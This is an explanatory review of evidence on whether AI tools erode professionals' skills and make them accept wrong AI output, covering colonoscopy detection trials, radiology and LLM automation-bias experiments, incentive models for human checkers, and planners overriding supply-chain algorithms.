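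Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have picked up the new search habit that Grover's commentators suspected, without losing a skill. Osmani raises the same possibility because he doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou describes an experiment consistent with this, in which people's eyes travelled less far across colonoscopy videos when detection software was running. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who trust the software to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall. The Polish study didn't measure how well doctors exposed the bowel wall, so this remains a guess.

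In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. Much of the commentary on the study has been less cautious.

### No fall in Japan or Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' performance at a Japanese centre that put detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. They studied examinations from January 2021 to December 2023, excluding those by novices, and matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked the doctors' successes and failures as a running total, where a lasting change in performance changes the slope.

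Over the three years, detection improved even in the rooms without the software for doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before it arrived. Doctors who had started below 25% neither improved nor declined when working unaided. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the result reassuring but points out that it comes from a single centre and that some of the researchers had developed the software.

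Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the Japanese data doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without the software and only 16 in those examined with it. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answers that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to make much difference, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the matching missed. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the team's main result. If patients could differ that much between the two groups, they could also have changed over three years in a way that hid a loss of skill.

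*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Norway in which doctors worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The target was at least 100 examinations per doctor in each period. Six experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations at the start, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% after its removal. The unaided results of seven less experienced doctors didn't change significantly either.

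The experienced doctors' results fell by 1.1 points between the two unaided periods. If the examinations are independent, the 95% range runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three, but with only six doctors the true range is wider. Three doctors got worse and three got better. The trial therefore found no sign of lost skill, but it can't exclude a moderate loss.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
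|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four centres in Poland | One centre in Japan | Three clinics in Norway |
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | No novices | 6 experienced, 7 less so |
| Software during the later unaided examinations | In use on other days | In use in other rooms | Removed |
| Period | About six months | Three years | About a year or more per experienced doctor |
| What counted as a find | Adenoma or cancer | Adenoma | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
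| Unaided examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 2,356, all after | Experienced doctors: 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| Unaided detection | Fell by 6.0 points | Did not decline | Experienced doctors: fell by 1.1 points, within chance |

### What could reconcile the results

Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a bad habit could have shown up in Poland but worn off in Norway. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between aided and unaided work, for much longer, without getting worse, which suggests that alternating isn't enough to cause the problem.

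Different measures might explain part of the gap. In Poland, the fall was in less advanced growths, many of which are probably small. The Norwegian measure excludes growths under 5 mm, so it could have missed a similar fall. Again, this doesn't explain the Japanese result, because the researchers there counted adenomas of all sizes.

Doctors can also have the software without relying on it. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with it than without it, and some of the Norwegian doctors found its sound disturbing. People who mostly ignore a system are unlikely to lose skill because of it. The Japanese doctors did find more polyps with the software on, but they worked at a centre that had helped develop it, so they may have known its weaknesses better than most users, though nobody tested this.

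The Japanese study lasted three years, which gives skill more time to fade than three months does. It also gives doctors time to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and that improvement could hide a loss. A control group that never used the software would have shown how much doctors improve without it, but none of the three studies had one.

A small loss would fit all three studies. If regular use of the software lowered unaided detection by two or three points, the Polish and Norwegian results would both be within the range of chance, and general improvement could have hidden the loss in Japan. The Japanese and Norwegian results would also fit no loss, in which case the Polish fall came from chance, different patients or something else that happened that winter. A lasting loss of six points or more among experienced doctors looks less likely than it did when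 only the Polish study existed.

Some reviews don't yet take this into account. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched the medical literature until August 2026 and still treats the Polish study as its only direct evidence of lost skill, though it classes the finding as a signal rather than an established effect. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) compares the Polish and Norwegian results and, more fairly, calls the evidence inconsistent.

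### A much larger study of aided detection

The US veterans' health service ran a far bigger study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026). It used cluster randomisation, assigning whole facilities rather than individual patients to receive GI Genius or go without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports results from more than 334,000 colonoscopies. At the 42 facilities with the devices (269 doctors), adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At the 97 control facilities (547 doctors), it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%, so the devices added about five percentage points.

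That says nothing direct about unaided skill, because Dominitz and colleagues measured only what these doctors found with the devices available.

Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, suggests in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit. The same doctors often worked both with and without it in those trials, so if using it had made them worse at unaided work, the software would have looked better by comparison. But the control facilities in the veterans' study did not use the technology, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's news report *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Detection still rose at the facilities that had it, so lost skill among the comparison doctors can't fully explain the benefit.

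### Cancer specialists who felt their intuition rusting

Outside colonoscopy, most of the evidence comes from what people notice in themselves. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with staff at a North American hospital system who were starting to use AI to plan radiation treatment. The software drafts a plan for irradiating the tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and staff review and adjust it. The 42 participants included 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists and seven dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

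Planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better, but after a few months some staff grew uneasy. An oncologist with 16 years' experience said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

The researchers also saw people change how they worked. One dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two once she had seen the AI's version. She was getting less practice at comparing alternatives, which is how atrophy would be expected to start. Some of the veterans, however, kept practising on difficult cases. One oncologist with 20 years' experience said he ignored the AI's plan when a patient's anatomy was unusual, which was when his judgement mattered most.

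None of this measures how much skill anyone lost. The only unaided test was an informal workshop exercise, in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without the AI and took longer than they used to. There was no comparison group. People are also unreliable judges of how software affects them. In the veterans' hospitals, 40% of the doctors who answered a survey thought the devices had made no difference to their detection rate, although the average rate had gone up. The cancer specialists could likewise be overestimating or underestimating the AI's effect on their skills.

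No study in radiology or pathology seems to have measured experienced doctors' unaided performance before and after a long period of using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for such studies in every specialty and found none in either field. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling. The closest evidence for radiologists is an experiment on breast scans, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. The readers may have been less attentive only while they expected that support.

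Breast screening would be a good place to study whether clinicians lose skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 participants, AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If other programmes adopt AI support, radiologists will read far fewer scans. The trial compared two ways of screening women, so it doesn't show how reading fewer scans affects radiologists' skill.

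### A trial that would settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a time with AI and for a time without it, in random order. Such a trial would be much better than a simple before-and-after comparison. However, any skill a doctor lost while using the AI might still be missing in the period without it, which would blur the comparison. Keeping two separate groups would avoid this:

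1. Every doctor works without the software for several months, which gives each of them a starting rate.
2. Hospitals drawn at random get the software for at least a year, while the others carry on without it.
3. During that year, the hospitals with the software switch it off on certain days, and chance decides which patients come on those days. Researchers compare the results with those from the control hospitals on the same days.
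4. The hospitals then remove the software, and researchers follow both groups for another six months.

If unaided detection fell both among doctors who had used the software and among those who hadn't, the cause would be something other than the AI, such as different patients or a heavier workload. If it fell only among doctors who had used the software and recovered within weeks of its removal, they had probably picked up a habit. A fall that lasted for months after the removal would be much better evidence of atrophy.

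The trial would need many more doctors than any of the three colonoscopy studies had. Suppose each doctor does 100 unaided examinations at the start and 100 later, and that true changes again vary between doctors with a standard deviation of 8 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a six-point loss, researchers would need about 45 doctors in each group. For a three-point loss they would need about 180, and somewhat more if doctors at the same hospital tend to change by similar amounts. The veterans' study had 816 doctors, so a health service of that size could run the trial.

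The control group raises an ethical problem because its patients would go without a tool that may help them. Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software in 2025 because nobody knew whether it prevented cancer or deaths. That uncertainty makes a control group easier to justify, though the veterans' results weaken the case somewhat, since about five more patients in every hundred had an adenoma found where the devices were available.

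Radiologists could run a version that puts no patient at risk. Before their hospital adopted AI, they would read a set of old scans with known outcomes. Every six months afterwards, they would read a different, equally difficult set with the AI off. Colleagues at hospitals without AI would read the same sets. Researchers could include more cancers than radiologists see in ordinary screening, so each session would provide far more information. People may concentrate harder in a test than at the end of a long shift, so a good score would show that a radiologist still had the skill but not that she used it every day.

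## Do people still catch the machine's mistakes?

A radiologist who reads scans well without software can still approve a wrong result when she uses it. She hasn't lost any skill, so testing her without the software would not reveal the problem. To measure it, researchers have to show people incorrect automated results and count how many people accept them.

### Watching gauges in a simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to show that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people steered and managed the fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator on a personal computer while an automatic system monitored the gauges. They had to step in whenever the system missed a fault.

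Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had already described the main set-up, with 24 adults, in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. The gauges developed 16 faults every ten minutes. For some participants the system's reliability stayed constant, and it caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of them and nine for the other half. For everyone else it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The researchers told all the participants that the system was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

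Both groups had been good at spotting faults by hand. People with the changeable system were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant system caught far fewer. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. The researchers switched the system off for the last 20 minutes of the final session. The people who had used the constant system improved but still did worse than the others.

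The constant system's reliability made no significant difference to complacency. People whose system missed seven faults every ten minutes had to step in about every 86 seconds, yet they were as complacent as people whose system missed two. A mediocre system can therefore make people complacent too, if its performance is steady. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently with either kind of system. Complacency seems to require other work that competes for attention, which doctors and loan officers nearly always have.

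The participants were not professionals, so experts might have done better. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found automation bias in both groups, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

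### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI had produced the suggestions. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

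When the AI's suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, they rated 20%, 25% and 46% correctly. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these cases wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would have seen almost no difference between the three groups.

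These figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping readers. A pilot study published in July 2026 avoids this problem. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They had found many of these cancers without the AI, so a lack of skill can't explain the fall.

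Readers did better, however, on the 14 scans where the AI wrongly marked something, correctly clearing 39%, up from 21% when they worked alone. They may have been good at dismissing bad marks, or they may have become readier to call any scan normal in the second round, which would explain both results. Their eye movements on the cancers the AI missed changed only slightly, from 0.47 fixations a second to 0.44. This suggests they mostly still looked at the scans but judged what they saw differently.

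Doctors who use language models can go wrong in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

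Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% range of about 8 to 20. This is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only in those three, the loss there was about 28 points.

The doctors would have made some of these mistakes without AI, but the trial had no unaided group, so it can't show how many. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, doctors who saw a wrong suggestion reached the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%), while doctors who worked unaided reached it in 19 of 47 (40%). That difference could be due to chance. Larger studies do find that people given wrong advice perform worse than they would alone. *From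 model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the effect.

Scepticism may not protect doctors much from an AI's mistakes. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classed some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. Physicians who thought the AI unreliable did much the same as those who trusted it.

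All these experiments used test cases or simulated patients, and errors were far more common than in a good working system. This could bias the results in either direction. Doctors may take more care when a real patient could be harmed, but they may also become less watchful when the system has been right for months. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, is mildly reassuring. It found that doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had helped with the consultation, so doctors were probably not copying its assessments wholesale, but this doesn't show how often they caught its mistakes.

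### Call screeners who overruled a faulty score

The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County whom Green mentions were better at resisting wrong advice. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each call's risk from 1 to 20. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

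A fault then caused the tool to misread some records, often by treating part of a family's history as blank. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff sent 66% of all the calls that the tool had marked mandatory on for investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

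The staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and 15% of the others, so the staff had picked out many of the families who needed help. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except in the top range.

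The staff hadn't simply ignored the tool, which would have produced the same pattern. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. This is still weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because most of the faulty scores were close to the right ones and the errors weren't assigned at random.

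These staff had information that the fault could not affect. They had heard the caller, unlike the tool, and could look up the original records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before scores were introduced. The radiologists had years of practice too, but they were looking at the same image as the AI, and the doctors with written cases had only the case and general reference sources. Both groups could use their own judgement to question the AI's answer, but they had no separate facts about the patient.

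Being able to check information independently may matter as much as skill. A loan officer who can phone an applicant's employer can discover that an income figure is false, while one who sees only the application form and the model's score has to notice that something looks odd.

In a study of hundreds of radiologists, described in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring and his collaborators found that the radiologists treated the AI's assessment as independent evidence, although it was often based on the same information they had. But they gave the AI too little weight overall. They did no better with it than without it, even though the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them.

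### Why careful checking pays less as systems improve

Suppose someone checks 200 cases a day and spends a minute on each. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, there are ten errors a day, or one for every 20 minutes of checking. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, there is one error every five days, or one for nearly 17 hours of checking.

Someone who catches 80% of the first system's errors still misses two a day, while someone who approves everything from the second misses one every five days. Complacency about a very good system can therefore lead to less harm than careful supervision of a mediocre one. It is most dangerous where a single error does great harm, or where a good system suddenly gets worse, as in Allegheny County, and its reviewers have stopped checking.

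*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out when a person who cares about both effort and results will accept an AI's answer:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose the effort of working out an answer counts as 1, and the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong add up to 10 on the same scale. A person who is right 90% of the time will then accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time. They will do this even if they aren't careless and know how accurate the AI is, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to them, though it may be worth a great deal to a patient.

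Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found something similar when he asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Ethan Mollick's account, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none. This goes further than the simulator experiment, where a system's level of reliability made no difference if it stayed constant.

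An employer could pay people to check carefully, but Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 why this gets expensive, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The employer usually can't see how hard someone is checking, so it has to pay for correct results instead. But when the AI is nearly always right, someone who checks nothing gets nearly the same results as someone who checks everything.

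Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Let p be the AI's error rate and e the checker's effort, from 0 to 1. In a simple case, the checker catches an error with probability e, and the effort costs him or her e²/2. The final answer is then right with probability

1 − p + pe

Suppose the employer pays the checker R for each right answer, and the AI is wrong with probability p. At effort level e, a little more effort raises the checker's expected pay at rate Rp and the burden of the work at rate e, so the checker chooses e = Rp. To get half effort (e = 0.5), the employer has to pay 10 per right answer when the AI is wrong 5% of the time and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. In either case, 0.125 would be enough to compensate the checker for the effort. Nearly all the pay is for answers that the AI got right.

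Better-designed payments for accuracy might cost less. Yin and colleagues prove that, for a risk-neutral checker, any such scheme has a minimum cost that grows with the logarithm of 1/p. This minimum only slightly more than doubles between those two error rates, but it still has no upper limit as the AI approaches perfection.

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm facing this cost may choose a less reliable system, delay using the AI, or accept its occasional failures. It also helps if the AI is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because people then know where to look for mistakes.

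Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus to people who catch them. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the checker in the example again puts in half effort. The average bonus is only 0.25 per case, however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or people will learn to spot the test. A hospital would also have to keep them out of patients' records.

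These models fit people who label data for a fee better than they fit doctors, who also care about their patients and may fear a lawsuit. In finance, where pay often depends on results, Colliard and Zhao make a related argument that better AI lets investment staff free-ride on it.

### Does lost skill make complacency worse?

People who are out of practice are right less often and need more effort to reach an answer, so they are probably more likely to accept the AI's. In the example above, suppose the person's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and the effort doubles. That person will now accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 60% of the time. Some of this extra trust is sensible, since someone who is right 80% of the time should usually defer to an AI that is right 90% of the time. It does harm when the person accepts answers from an AI that is less accurate than they are.

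Complacency could also speed up the loss of skill. In the model by Singh and colleagues, workers learn from the AI's failures, and if it failed one time in a hundred, they would need to work on about 98% of cases to keep their skill. *The Institutional Window* (2026) extends the model and finds that this share would drop to about 54% if carefully checking a correct answer taught workers half as much as diagnosing a failure. Workers who approve answers without really checking them would get none of this benefit. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, workers with more help also make less effort and so learn less. These arguments suggest that complacency and skill loss could reinforce each other, but they don't show that this happens.

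The closest evidence compares novices with experts. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions less than half as often as very experienced radiologists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI answers more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. But a novice differs from a rusty expert in many ways, including confidence and knowledge of how such systems fail. The simulator participants also became complacent about a task they had just shown they could do well, so being in practice isn't enough to prevent complacency.

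De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who joined after the scoring tool was introduced would catch as many errors as those who had learned without it, but they can't tell from their data. Research on generative AI is also inconclusive. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note that early studies are mostly short-term or correlational and don't establish a lasting decline once people stop using it.

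The colonoscopy researchers tracked doctors' unaided detection rates without planting false marks, and the researchers who planted errors did not follow the same doctors for years. Someone would have to do both to test the link directly. Chen's team could repeat its two rounds every year with the same readers and new scans, and check whether those whose unaided detection fell most also began to miss more of the cancers the AI missed.

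## Is planners' judgement worth keeping in supply chains?

Planners, the people who forecast demand and decide how much stock to order, often overrule their systems, and sales figures later show whether the planner or the system was closer. Researchers can therefore study thousands of real overrides instead of planting errors in test cases. There have also been real breakdowns, as in 2025, when cyberattacks forced several large companies to handle orders by hand.

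### One order, step by step

Suppose a shop sells about 20 kettles a day. It orders once a week and each delivery takes a week, so its current stock plus today's order must last 14 days.

1. **Forecast.** The system predicts sales of 280 over the 14 days. A planner can change that figure.
2. **Safety stock.** Sales vary, so the system adds a cushion. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 8 and each day is independent, the 14-day total has a standard deviation of 8 × √14, or about 30. A missed sale costs the shop £5 in profit and an unsold kettle costs £1 to keep. It should then hold enough to meet demand 5/(5 + 1), or 83%, of the time, which takes about 29 extra kettles. A planner can ask for a bigger or smaller cushion.
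3. **Order.** The target is 309. The shop has 150 kettles in stock or on the way, so the system orders 159. A planner can accept this number or override it.
4. **Exception.** The system flags anything unusual, such as a late delivery or a very large order, and a planner decides what to do.

In a highly automated company, planners may do only the last step, and only for the products that the system flags.

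*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese online retailer Alibaba built much of this logic into a neural network. The network sets a target for each product and subtracts the stock Alibaba already has or expects. By October 2025, it managed replenishment for everything Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

People have kept more of a role at JD.com, a rival retailer. *ORPR* (2025) reports a 30-day trial of a new ordering model there. For the trial, JD.com's managers favoured products with a high "automation rate", the share of the model's orders that the company carries out, to limit human interference in the comparison. This made the trial a cleaner test of the model, but it reveals little about the products where planners step in most.

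### What language models now do

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools that Microsoft gave the planners who oversee the supply of servers to its data centres. The first compares successive demand plans and drafts an email explaining what changed, who changed it and why. This used to take planners about a week and now takes minutes. The second answers questions such as how much it would cost to install some servers a week earlier. A language model turns the question into a small change in the company's mathematical planning model, existing software solves the changed model, and the language model puts the answer into words.

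Microsoft estimates that the question-answering tool cuts the time planners spend investigating the plan by about 23%. With GPT-4, it was about 90% accurate on a test that included some deliberately awkward questions. Planners used to take such questions to engineers, who did the mathematics, so planners have not lost that skill. But they may get less practice at working out why a plan looks odd, which they would need to be able to do to notice the tool's wrong answers.

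JD.com's language-model agents also draft the plan. In an example from *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025), someone asks for the computer department's November sales plan. The agents split the request into tasks, fetch past sales, write code to analyse them and produce the plan. Qi and colleagues, several of whom work at JD.com, report that weekly data processing and analysis takes about 40% less time and that stock availability rose by 2–3%.

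People have a different role in NetSim, a newer JD.com system that He, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *SPORD*. NetSim simulates the possible routes from suppliers to customers, and an optimiser picks the best combination. Analysts used to spend weeks or months on each such project. Managers can now compare the recommended plan with close alternatives, for instance by swapping one warehouse for another. One reason He, Pan and colleagues wanted the simulation to follow the company's actual rules is that language models often propose plausible-sounding plans that can't be carried out.

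### A promotion the system does not know about

Suppose a colleague in marketing tells the planner that kettles will be on promotion in the second week and that sales should double. Expected demand over the 14 days is now 420, but the system's stock target is still 309. The shop would run out and miss about 111 sales, worth £555. Next week's order would arrive too late to help.

An extra kettle is worth ordering if the chance of selling it is more than 1/(5 + 1), or about 17%, so the planner should order the 111 even if the promotion will probably be cancelled. A planner who is too optimistic and expects sales to triple will order 251 extra kettles and have 140 left over, which is a normal week's sales. At £1 each, those leftovers still cost much less than missing the promotion. With fresh food that the shop has to throw away, the leftovers could easily cost more than the missed sales.

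This is the best case for an override, because the planner knows something important that the system doesn't. But someone could have entered the promotion into the system, and Alibaba's network already takes upcoming promotions into account. If so, the company needs the marketing department to share its plans more than it needs a planner's judgement about kettles. Somebody still has to estimate how much a promotion will raise sales, particularly for a product that has never had one.

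### Which forecast changes helped

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known study of the changes planners make to forecasts in practice. It covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes helped most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

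In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, which covers the same British-based companies, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report that forecasters at the food manufacturer changed 91% of the forecasts their expensive software produced. Across the three companies where changes helped, the average error fell by only 3.6 percentage points. In more than a third of the increases, the planner raised a forecast that was already too high. If the companies had allowed only reductions, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

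Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, often encouraged by colleagues in sales. They also think forecasters invent explanations for random ups and downs and make small changes to show that they are doing their job. Large changes take more courage, so forecasters tend to make them only when they have a good reason.

When forecasters at the fourth company, a national retailer, raised a forecast, the average error doubled from 32% to 65%. But they were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is naturally higher than the most likely level of sales, so the error figures are an unfair measure of their skill. A retailer that works this way can still end up allowing for shortages twice, once in the forecast and again as safety stock.

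*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a larger analysis, is less favourable to planners. Across about 147,000 forecasts pooled from six studies, planners' changes to the algorithm's forecasts typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. The analysis found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. Planners sometimes know about a promotion that the system has missed, but most of their changes probably have weaker grounds.

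### Do overrides make money?

A more accurate forecast doesn't always increase profit, because running out of a product can cost much more than overstocking it. Two field experiments that measured profit directly had opposite results.

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha of a chain selling car parts. Merchants (the staff who manage the product range) could overrule a tool that recommended removing products from stores. Their overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall. The overrides increased profit for products whose sales were still growing, which had little sales history for the tool to learn from, but reduced it for mature and declining products.

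In the later experiment, merchants at a spare-parts chain adjusted the forecast used by an inventory algorithm, which then did the remaining calculations. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that their changes raised profit by 4.92% compared with automation alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the online appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele.

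The appendix also shows how noisy changes can still improve a forecast. Let e be the algorithm's error and c the merchant's change. The variance of the new error is then

var(e) + var(c) + 2cov(e, c)

The merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by tending to offset the algorithm's errors, so the variance fell by about 1,770. If the merchants had known less about the products, changes of the same size would have made the forecasts worse.

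The fifth of products with the highest gross margin (unit margin times sales in the previous year) accounted for about 97% of the net gain in profit. For products between the 20th and 40th percentiles, automation alone earned more. Yet the merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, regardless of how much those products earned. The chain could probably have kept the whole gain by letting merchants change forecasts only for the top fifth.

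Neither experiment directly compared changing an algorithm's inputs with changing its outputs, and the two involved different decisions and products. They therefore don't establish that people should change only the inputs, though that may be right. In both experiments, the merchants' changes helped with new products.

Chen and colleagues offer a theory of when human judgement should help. They consider a person who limits an algorithm's decisions, such as a petrol station manager who won't charge more than $5.00 a gallon because the station around the corner charges $4.80. If the algorithm keeps improving with more data, the limit eventually adds nothing. The limit can still help if the algorithm lacks an important fact, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from faulty data, because more sales history would not fix those problems.

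### People and language models in an ordering game

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools in a classroom, where 69 people played an ordering game based on real sales data. The standard formula scored 0.376 on a measure of profit, and people who could override it scored 0.466. A language model that could see the formula's recommendation scored 0.482 by itself and 0.534 when a person made the final decision. Most combinations of people and AI do worse than the better of the two alone, so this is an unusually good result for human judgement.

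How people took part mattered a great deal. When the language model placed the orders and people could only advise it every four rounds, the score was 0.464, no better than the model's score without them. Many companies have roughly this role in mind for planners once agents do the ordering.

People helped most when something had gone wrong or was about to change. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on the way, and the language model didn't always correct for this. Players noticed the problem and ordered more. They also cut orders for a blazer in summer and raised them towards autumn. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might handle such cases without help. Since this was a class playing a game, the useful judgement may have been closer to common sense than to skill built up over years in the job.

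### When Alibaba took away the final say

In a test on Tmall from August 2020 to November 2021, Alibaba made its algorithm's purchasing decisions final. Previously, its human buyers had received recommendations that they could ignore. In *AI vs. Human Buyers*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that the algorithms ran out of stock less often than the buyers while holding less inventory.

The difference was especially clear during Covid lockdowns. Buyers panicked and placed larger orders, yet their products sold out more often. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* explains that suppliers took longer to deliver large orders when every retailer wanted more. An algorithm that had learned how suppliers respond could allow for this. This weakens the case for keeping people mainly for emergencies, because experienced buyers made this one worse.

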